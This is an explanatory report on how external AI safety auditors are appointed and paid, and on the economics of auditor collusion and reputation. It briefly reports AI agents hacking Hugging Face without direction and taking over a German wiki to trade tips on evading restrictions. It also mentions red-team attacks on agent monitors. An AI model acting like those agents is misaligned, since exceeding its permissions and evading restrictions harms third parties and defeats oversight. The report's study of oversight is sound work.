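# Conflicts of interest and loyalty incentives for externally appointed AI safety auditors

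## Who audits AI developers from outside, and who appoints them

An external auditor of an AI developer is a person or organisation from outside the company that assesses its models, safeguards or safety practices. The developers are the few companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The auditing field is tiny by comparison. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated in KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC (2026). Most of these organisations are nonprofits. Almost all of them need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public, and most questions about their independence arise from this need.

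### What the auditors do

The most familiar task is testing a model, often shortly before its release. The auditor gives the model questions or staged scenarios and studies its responses. Some tests measure ability in areas such as hacking or biology, while others look for bad behavior, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. In 2024 the American and British government institutes ran their first joint test, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

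Auditors also review the reports in which a developer sets out its own view of the risks, which requires judging an argument as well as testing the model. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the automation of AI research relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring data and a staff survey, which it only summarized. METR had seen some of that material through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Outside readers cannot repeat such a check and have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

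Inspecting safeguards is more adversarial. In March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member finished three weeks of attacks on part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI in October. Government testers do this too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says an American team found two security holes in the company's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack on them that worked about half the time.

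Investigating incidents is the newest of these jobs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then brought in two METR employees and a contractor to write a post-mortem. METR told CNBC that it took no payment for the work.

The organisations that recur in this field are:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.
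- Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit whose current work at OpenAI is to check the company's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.
- Goodfire, a specialist in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes.
- Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.
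- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

### Three parties, and a split between mandate and appointment

An audit of an AI developer usually involves three parties: the public, the developer and the auditor. The public wants to know whether the company's systems are safe but cannot check for itself, while the developer holds the evidence and has a stake in the answer. The auditor's mandate, meaning what it is to find out and for whom, therefore comes largely from the public. But the appointer, the party that selects the auditor and can decline to renew the engagement, is usually the developer. A house buyer, by contrast, appoints the surveyor whose report he reads. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level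 access in AI safety push* reports that experts see a problem for independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

There are practical reasons for the split. The developer owns the systems, so outsiders need its consent to examine them unless a statute compels access. No public office hires AI auditors on the public's behalf. Much of the evidence is also unfit for publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so a trusted outsider has to examine it and report conclusions. A company that hands over such material will want to choose who receives it. The pool of qualified auditors is also small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British assurance consultancy Adelard, told KPBS that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in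 their careers.

A company's board of directors can take the public's place as the party an auditor reports to. It has the authority to appoint an auditor and demand answers from management. But a board has duties to the company, so reporting to the board alone does not amount to reporting to the public.

### Four arrangements

Arrangements differ in who selects the auditor, who pays, and who receives the report.

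A contracted evaluator works for the developer, which chooses it, sets the scope, pays the fee and reads the findings first. Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks close to this, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought Goodfire's work resembled contract work.

Some nonprofit reviewers charge developers no fee and publish under their own names. METR, the main example, is funded by donors and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models, and uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The developer still decides whether the review takes place.

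An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. The term does not specify who pays. Anthropic funds one embedding partner, the consulting firm Accenture, while another, METR, uses its own money.

When a statute mandates an auditor, the developer cannot choose to go without one. Under a model that Fathom promotes, government would license "independent verification organisations" and authorise them to test whether developers meet safety criteria. CNBC reports that California, Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps in that direction. Depending on how legislators write the statute, the developer may still be able to choose its auditor.

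| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluator | The developer | The developer | The developer first; the public if the developer agrees |
| Unpaid nonprofit reviewer | The developer, by granting access | Donors | The developer and the public |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | The developer or donors | The developer and, on varying terms, the public |
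| Auditor required by law | The developer or a regulator, depending on the statute | Depends on the statute | Whoever the statute names |

The government institutes fit none of these rows well. Taxpayers fund them and they answer to ministers, so they don't depend on developers for money. But their agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary, like METR's.

### From the summer's incidents to embedded evaluators

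Outside review was a specialist concern until the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face without human direction. Researchers then found an earlier episode that the company had kept quiet about. Agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board for tips on evading restrictions (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Anthropic also had safety incidents. On 9 September one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

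Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a three-step plan for slowing AI development. The first step asks every frontier developer to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The later steps call for common safety standards among companies in democratic countries and for coordination with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once, without waiting for rivals. He wrote that the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. They would verify that Anthropic follows its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models' alignment during training.

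Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). He called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, but many safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of that promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

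Anthropic announced on 18 September that its first partner would be Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, a surprising choice in a field of small nonprofits. Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic conceded that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but thought the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run.

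The METR arrangement followed on 15 October and is the fullest version of embedding so far. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of architecture details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when there is a strong enough reason. Other METR employees, including those on other Anthropic projects, cannot see the team's work.

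METR's team is in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. In the lowest tier, an auditor carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is now working in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Auditors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. The top tier adds employee-like access. In the upper two tiers, Anthropic keeps a contractual right to redact reports before publication, but only for narrow categories of material fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In October, METR was the only auditor in the top tier. Anthropic described its other partnerships,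 including the one with Accenture, as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic compares this arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, which sends them whether or not the bank agrees, while the six people from METR came by invitation. Amodei called their access permanent, but it depends on Anthropic's own promise.

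As of December 2026, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators of this kind. All three signed the White House accord of 29 September, in which developers promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but the accord does not specify how much access they must give.

Google had some outside testing under way before the pledges. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, of external evaluations inside cryptographically secure environments, to make benchmark results more trustworthy. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said of Amodei's essay that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). At the end of September, Google gave the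 US government early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, again voluntarily, according to El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?*.

Meta has worked with METR on pilot risk assessments. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and suggested that AI companies review one another's models. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) noted that he did not explicitly commit xAI to outside evaluators. Reviewers from competing companies would not depend on the company they audit, but their rivalry with it would also be a secondary interest.

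### Conflict of interest, independence and capture

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as money, a job or a friendship, that could influence an auditor's judgement, whether or not it does. Accenture has a clear conflict because, while Faculty evaluates Anthropic's models, Accenture also has a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic to promote the use of the company's tools in other businesses. KPBS found that the two firms' press releases did not address this. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators with no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition.

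Independence in fact means that secondary interests do not affect the auditor's judgement. METR has disclosed that some of the people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. If they wrote what they would have written without those relationships, they were independent in fact. Outsiders cannot observe whether they did, and the evaluators themselves may not be able to tell.

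Outsiders can judge an auditor's independence in appearance, which means whether a reasonable person who knew all the facts would trust its judgement. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. They can both be right, since money is only one kind of tie. One critic's doubt does not settle whether METR appears independent, but an informed outsider would want to weigh the ties that Sacks points to.

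Capture is a lasting shift in an overseer's judgement towards the interests of those it oversees. Freedman told CNBC that auditors that depend on the large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. This is a forecast, and Freedman's organisation promotes government licensing as the remedy. Unlike a conflict of interest, which can exist on the day of the appointment and which the auditor can disclose, capture builds up over repeated engagements, and a captured auditor may sincerely believe that its reports are fair.

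## When it pays an auditor to soften a finding, and what reputation does about it

An auditor can soften a finding without writing anything false. It can call a serious weakness a moderate one, leave a failed test out of the summary, or stop testing when the results start to look bad. Some auditors drift into this without noticing, but others do it deliberately because they expect to gain. Economists have studied that deliberate choice since the 1980s, mostly in the context of factory managers, company accounts and bond ratings, but the reasoning applies wherever the audited party can reward or punish the auditor.

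### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

Much of this work builds on a model that the economist Jean Tirole published in 1986. An owner employs a worker and pays a supervisor to watch him. The worker knows whether conditions are good or bad, but the owner does not. In good conditions, the worker can meet his target with little effort, blame bad conditions and keep the benefit. Sometimes the supervisor finds proof that conditions were good. She cannot forge proof, but she can hide it and report that she found nothing, and the worker will pay her up to the amount he would lose if the truth came out. Tirole's solution is for the owner to promise the supervisor a reward for proof at least as large as the worker's best offer, which stops the collusion but makes honest supervision expensive.

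The worker can offer something other than money. An AI developer could offer its auditor a renewed engagement or better access next time. The remedy is harder to apply to AI audits because it needs an owner who can offer more than the worker can. The public has the most to gain from a truthful audit of an AI developer, but it usually has no contract with the auditor and doesn't reward it for reporting problems.

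Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to a second kind of deal, in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop looking. This is harder to detect than a false report, because an auditor that agreed to a narrow scope has no hidden result that test logs or colleagues could reveal. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the owner can ignore this kind of deal if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up, but neither condition is safe to assume for a frontier AI model.

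*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) applied the idea to company audits, where shareholders rely on an auditor's report about a manager who knows more than they do. Audits in the model are imperfect, so a clean report may be an honest mistake, which gives the auditor and the manager room to collude. A manager who faces a larger punishment will also offer a larger bribe to escape it, which complicates the use of heavy penalties to keep managers honest. The same should hold for AI developers. If a bad report can delay the launch of a new model, the developer has far more reason to want a soft one than if the report has no consequences. Rules that give audits more weight therefore also need to protect auditors better.

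Kofman and Lawarrée also distinguished internal auditors, who are free but collude, from external ones, who are expensive but honest. Under the best contract in their model, the owner may send in external auditors at random. But they assumed that external auditors are honest, which is not clearly true of an AI safety auditor that needs the developer's invitation to return. Their later paper, *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), drops this assumption. In its model, auditors may be honest or dishonest, and the owner cannot tell which. To deter collusion, the owner has to reward all of them for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. Alternatively, the owner can tolerate some collusion, but then the threat of an audit deters managers less.

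### What a client is worth

The American accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained in 1981 how a client gains leverage over an ordinary auditor. The first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the business works. A rival would have to start from the beginning, so the incumbent can charge more than its costs for as long as it keeps the client. Economists call this stream of profit a quasi-rent. The auditor loses it if the client leaves, so the client can use the threat of leaving to put pressure on the auditor. AI auditors also build up knowledge specific to a client. The six METR employees inside Anthropic will learn tools and procedures that are of little use anywhere else.

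But DeAngelo also argued that having many clients discourages an auditor from cheating. The auditor earns a quasi-rent from each client, and it could lose them all if it cheats to please one client and the others find out. The profits from the other clients work like a bond that the auditor forfeits if it is caught. She concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, other things being equal.

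A simple condition captures the trade-off. It is an illustration only, and it leaves out conscience, professional pride and the law. Softening pays when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *L*

Here *p* is how much reporting the finding in full raises the auditor's chance of losing the engagement, and *V* is what the engagement is worth. The chance that the softening is later discovered is *q*, and *L* is what the auditor loses if it is.

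Suppose a frank report raises the chance of losing a $3 million engagement by 30 percentage points. Frankness costs the auditor $0.9 million on average. If softening the finding has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $5 million, softening costs only $0.5 million on average, so it pays. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the average cost of softening rises to $1 million, which is more than the cost of frankness. The two costs are equal when the chance of exposure is 18%.

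DeAngelo's argument enters through *L*. Suppose the $5 million represents five other clients, each of which would withdraw $1 million worth of business after a scandal. Changing the number of other clients then moves the break-even point:

| Other clients | Loss on exposure | Exposure chance above which softening stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | None: softening always pays |
| 4 | $4 million | 22.5% |
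| 5 | $5 million | 18% |
| 10 | $10 million | 9% |
| 20 | $20 million | 4.5% |

An auditor with 20 other clients has reason to be honest even if it expects only a 1 in 20 chance of exposure for softening a finding. With four other clients, even a 1 in 5 chance is not enough to deter it. Delay weakens the deterrent further. If exposure comes five years later and the auditor discounts the future at 10% a year, a loss of $5 million counts as about $3.1 million today. At a 1 in 5 chance of exposure, softening costs only about $0.62 million on average, so it pays again.

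DeAngelo's argument concerns whole firms, but a large firm does not make decisions as a single body. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined local offices of the Big Five, the largest American audit firms of the time. Every client made up less than 0.2% of its firm's audited sales, but the average client made up around 8% of its local office's. The office signs the contract, runs the audit and issues the report, and its partners may earn less if a big client leaves.

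Reynolds and Francis examined 2,439 companies that had reported a loss or negative operating cash flow for 1996. Auditors gave 224 of them a going-concern warning, which means that the auditor has substantial doubt whether the company can survive another year. Issuing a warning is risky for the auditor, since earlier research had found that companies change auditors more often after receiving one. An office's biggest clients received more warnings than comparable small ones, the opposite of what would be expected if dependence on fees had dominated. A second test, on the accounting estimates that managers can use to make profits look better, gave a similar result. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors are stricter with big clients because a failure there would do more damage to their reputation and bring larger lawsuits.

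This is evidence against the view that an auditor always gives way to a client it depends on, but the study assumed that auditors treat small clients objectively, so it would not have detected general leniency. An average across some 400 offices is also weak evidence about one office with one extraordinary client. Francis sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, as evidence on a proposal to stop auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit. He saw no support in it for the fear that large fees make auditors less objective. He also held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five.

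### When reputation fails: the rating agencies

The strongest believers in reputation think it prevents misconduct better than regulation does. In a University of Washington article about the Enron scandal, the finance professor Jonathan Karpoff argued that the financial value of a law-abiding reputation is the best way to prevent such cases. Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. After the subprime mortgage crisis, critics accused them of deliberate laxity for giving top grades to complex mortgage securities that later collapsed. The agencies also appealed to reputation, replying that laxity would have been far too dangerous for theirs.

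Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that reply in a formal model. Some rating agencies in the model always tell the truth, while others say whatever earns them the most over time, and investors cannot tell which kind an agency is. An agency's reputation is the investors' estimate of the chance that it is the truthful kind. An agency with a better reputation can charge more for a high rating. A low rating earns it nothing, because the project then goes unfunded. The agency also has income from simpler business, which it loses if its reputation collapses.

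Reputation keeps the self-interested agency honest in this model only if a large enough share of its income comes from the simpler business. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that it is lax. When its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time, because a trusted agency can charge more for a false rating than a less trusted one can.

To support their model, Mathis and colleagues pointed out that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA, the top rating, had risen over the previous eight years. The rise fits their model, but analysts could also have given too many AAA ratings in good faith if they believed in a faulty rating model. Jeon and Lovo (2013) report in *Credit Rating Industry* that in 2007 Fitch was using a model that assumed constantly rising house prices and would break down if they fell by 2%.

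Researchers also disagree about why reputation works when it does. Elamin (2012), in *Believe Only What You See*, argued that Mathis and colleagues credit reputation with what verification achieves. In their basic model every bad project defaults, so every false rating comes to light. Elamin removed this feature and found that if nobody can ever check a rating, there is no equilibrium in which the agency reveals everything it knows, however much it cares about its future income. If outsiders can check each rating with some fixed probability, even a small one, full honesty becomes possible as long as the agency is patient enough. Even certain verification does not help if the agency is too impatient.

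Elamin argued that rating agencies did a decent job with ordinary bonds because analysts could compare a bond's rating with the issuing company's accounts. Mortgage products were harder to check, since the prospectus often gave only scanty information about the loans inside. Even after a default, outsiders struggled to tell a bad rating from bad luck.

He also doubted that a scandal in one line of business destroys income from the others. Moody's revenue from complex products fell sharply after the crisis, while its other rating revenue dipped slightly and began to grow again in 2008. Jeon and Lovo note that the big agencies remained very powerful after losing their reputations. One explanation they discuss is that regulators had written ratings into their rules, so borrowers needed a rating whether or not investors believed it. A law that requires AI developers to have an auditor could create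 the same kind of captive demand.

Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, pointed out that a rating agency wants investors to think it credible, but also wants the companies that pay for ratings to think it lenient. Where only a few companies issue the products being rated, agencies may inflate ratings to build a private reputation for leniency with those companies.

### Arthur Andersen

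Arthur Andersen, the smallest of the Big Five accounting firms, is the usual example of an auditor that collapsed when it lost its reputation. It audited Enron, an energy trading company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Andersen then admitted that its staff had shredded and deleted documents about Enron, and Risk.net soon published an article, *Reputational risk*, on whether the firm would survive. Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

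*Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after the firm admitted shredding documents. The drop averaged 2%, and 4% for clients of the Houston office that had audited Enron, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002). Chaney and Philipich took this as a sign that investors had lost faith in Andersen's audits. If they were right, companies have good reason to avoid a discredited auditor, so an auditor's reputation does act as the bond DeAngelo described.

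*The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* (Nelson, Price and Rountree, 2008) explains the same fall without appealing to a loss of reputation. Oil prices dropped sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients were in different industries from its rivals' clients. Together, these facts could account for the extra losses, including those in Houston. Two other Enron-related events also offered little support for a reputation effect. The share-price evidence is therefore contested, and the 2% figure is weak support for any conclusion.

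Andersen's collapse had mixed causes. The firm was criminally charged with obstructing justice, not with careless auditing, and Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, attributed a decline in its reputation to the indictment. An auditor that softened its findings without destroying its files might have suffered much less.

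Andersen's fall is also weak evidence that fear of exposure keeps auditors honest. The firm had a famous name and many clients, so by DeAngelo's reasoning it should have been willing to lose any one of them. Reynolds and Francis had found no sign of leniency towards big clients in a sample that included Andersen, and Enron went bankrupt only 15 months after they finished their draft. One possible explanation is that the people who handled the Enron account had more to lose from Enron's departure than the firm as a whole did.

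Andersen's auditors may also have had less to lose from exposure than the firm did. Blouin, Grein and Rountree traced where Andersen's clients went afterwards and found that some followed their old audit team to its new firm, even though Andersen's reputation was gone. This was especially common where switching to a new team would have been costly. Companies with more reason to worry about their own managers' conduct tended to break with the team.

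### Few clients and slow evidence in AI

The first difficulty in AI auditing is that there are only about five frontier developers to work for. Even an auditor that worked for all five would have only four other clients to lose, and in the worked example, softening a finding would be profitable unless the chance of exposure was above 22.5%. Many auditors work with fewer than five developers, so they have even fewer other clients to lose.

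It is also unclear whether the other developers would leave an auditor that softened a finding. DeAngelo's argument assumes that clients want a credible auditor, which makes sense for a company that sells shares to investors who read its accounts. An AI developer may want credibility with governments or business customers, but it may also be happy with an auditor known to be lenient. In a market this small, an auditor could do well with the private reputation for leniency that Frenkel describes. The penalty for softening would then have to come from donors, governments or the press.

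Accenture's size may discourage it from softening findings, because it has many clients outside AI and a scandal at Anthropic could hurt its business with all of them. But Faculty, which does the evaluating, is more like Andersen's Houston office. Its managers may care more about one prominent AI client than about the reputation of the much larger consulting group. Whether DeAngelo's argument applies to Accenture therefore depends partly on how much of Faculty's own work comes from Anthropic.

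The larger difficulty is verification. The internal evidence behind METR's review of Anthropic's report on automated AI research is hard to verify, much more like Elamin's mortgage products than his bonds. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion cannot easily tell whether the auditor softened it, made a mistake, or saw something reassuring that it is not allowed to disclose. Inspecting a sample of audits a second time would directly raise the chance of exposing a softened finding, and Elamin's result suggests that even occasional checks could matter, at least for an auditor that plans to stay in business.

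Errors may also surface late or never. A company with false accounts eventually runs out of cash, as Enron did, but a dangerous weakness in an AI model may cause no harm because nobody exploits it before the developer replaces the model. If harm occurs, investigators may not trace it to that weakness, or know that an auditor had found it. By then the people who wrote the report may have changed jobs. Each of these possibilities lowers *q* or makes the loss more remote.

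Most AI auditors are also new. In a model that Jeon and Lovo published in 2012, a new rating agency must reach a certain standing within a limited time to survive. They found that this pressure makes fully truthful ratings less believable, whereas an established and patient agency can commit to telling the truth. The parallel with AI is loose, since donors can keep a young nonprofit going for years without a track record. An auditor that has to win its next agreement within months is closer to the newcomer in the model.

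Some factors discourage softening. Several organisations now examine OpenAI's systems, so if one auditor leaves out a weakness that another reports, readers will notice the gap. Failures also do not always stay hidden, as the discovery of the German wiki episode showed. And a donor-funded nonprofit may have more at stake than its number of clients suggests. If exposure would cost it $20 million in future donations, even a 0.1 chance of exposure means an expected loss of $2 million, more than twice the $0.9 million it would save by softening.

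Individual reputations may also discourage auditors from softening findings. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* describes a panel of well-known people who judge AI answers on politics and breaking news, and claims that their public standing makes "quiet capture, pressure, or expedient compromise materially harder". That is plausible for experts who have spent decades building their reputations and can afford to lose one assignment. But Forum AI is describing its own service and offers no data on whether famous evaluators are stricter. Fame also helps only if outsiders can discover a bad judgement, which is easier with an answer about the news than with a confidential test of a monitoring system.

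### The incentive to overstate risk

An auditor can also gain by overstating a finding. Many organisations in this field were founded by people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they raise money from donors who share that fear. Frightening results get more press coverage than dull ones, and colleagues may admire the person who finds a new danger. An auditor has an incentive to overstate when the expected gain in donations, attention or standing exceeds the chance of exposure times the loss it would bring. The chance of exposure may be low here too, because if a developer adds safeguards after an alarming report and nothing bad happens, nobody can say for certain whether the report was exaggerated.

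*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a version of this criticism. It compares research on scheming, the idea that an AI model might secretly pursue aims of its own, with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s. The ape researchers were so eager to find language that they read too much into anecdotes. The paper describes similar risks in AI research: striking examples, weak controls, and a small, close-knit group of authors who already believed in the danger. The criticism carries some weight because it came from an organisation that tests models itself. METR's assurance that it takes no money from AI companies does not address this suspicion, which is about donors who worry about AI.

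Research gives some support to the worry that concern for reputation can distort an auditor's findings. Reynolds and Francis found that auditors gave more warnings to large clients, apparently to protect themselves, but their data could not show whether the extra warnings were justified. A VoxEU column on rating agencies made the more general point that caring about one's reputation is not the same as caring about reliable ratings. In the theoretical model behind it, which Jeon and Lovo attribute to Mariano, an agency that wants to look well informed but doubts its own evidence will say what everyone already expects. An AI auditor in that position would lean towards alarm if its peers expected danger, and towards reassurance if they expected the AI model to be harmless.

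An auditor who overstates a risk faces a much stronger opponent than one who understates it. The developer knows the system better than anyone, usually sees the report early, and has the motive and the money to correct an overstatement. It can also decline to invite the auditor back. If the auditor understates a risk, only the developer knows, and it benefits from the understatement. Some evaluators have also published results that would disappoint an alarmist donor. In 2025 METR reported a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. This result does not prove that METR is unbiased, and the trial was not an audit, but an organisation that cared only about alarm would have had little reason to publish it.

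The reply is weaker where the developer gains from alarm. A company that wants stricter rules for its rivals, or wants its product to seem powerful, may not object to a report that describes AI in general as dangerous. It will care much more about the report's conclusions on its own safeguards. An auditor could therefore please both its donors and the developer in the same report, by warning about where AI is heading while finding that this company is managing its own risks well.

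## Who pays the auditor

An AI auditor can get its funding from the developer, donors, investors or a government. All of them have some interest in what the auditor reports, so funding arrangements differ mainly in how much the payer can pressure the auditor and whether outsiders can know who is paying.

### Fees from the developer

Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for "fair market value" because it wants evaluation to become an industry like older, larger ones. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also takes no grants or investments, outside its contracts, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Otherwise, a developer could reward a favourable report by donating to Apollo's general research.

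With a fixed fee, Apollo earns the same from an evaluation whether the result is good or bad, but a good result may still earn it more in the long run if the developer comes back. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder whether its business will dry up. The minimum terms in the researchers' September open letter, as The Straits Times reported them, exclude evaluators that developers own or govern and any payment that depends on findings, but they do not exclude ordinary fees, so the risk remains.

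Anthropic's own standard, published in October, is stricter: evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Whether that breaks the standard depends again on whether one looks at Accenture as a whole or Faculty alone. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That money is for building capacity, so Accenture's fee may be much smaller. But even the full $200 million would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. For Faculty alone, Anthropic would be a very large client.

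A developer's fee is easier to judge when everyone knows about it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, learned this from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it released in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned and paid for the work, but its contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper. In January 2025, a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, though it had verbally promised not to train on them.

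Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch would hold back to check whether scores were genuine. When Epoch later built a harder tier of problems, it disclosed that OpenAI was paying for it.

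In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored around 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version in December and let it use more computing power, so Epoch's result did not prove cheating. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed a problem or a score. But mathematicians had contributed their work and readers had trusted the benchmark without knowing that OpenAI funded it, and many of them would have wanted to know.

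### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

There is no case in AI where only the payer changed, but the American bond market of the 1970s comes close. Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

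John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this overlap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). They compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's, which served as the benchmark, before and after S&P changed its fees. A better economy or safer borrowers should have raised both agencies' ratings, so a rise at S&P alone would point to a change at S&P.

When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. Once issuers paid instead, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only where S&P could expect higher fees or where the bond was of lower credit quality. This pattern is the strongest part of the study because a general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised its ratings of other bonds too, whereas a wish to please paying customers should matter most when the customer is valuable or badly needs a better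 grade.

The study shows that S&P became more lenient, but its ratings didn't necessarily become less accurate, since they might have been too harsh before. In a 2014 paper on the same change of business model, Samuel Bonsall found signs that ratings became more informative. He suggested that companies share more private information with an agency they pay. An AI developer might also show more of its files to an auditor it pays. Payment would then give the auditor better evidence but also make its judgment more lenient, and outsiders would struggle to separate the two effects.

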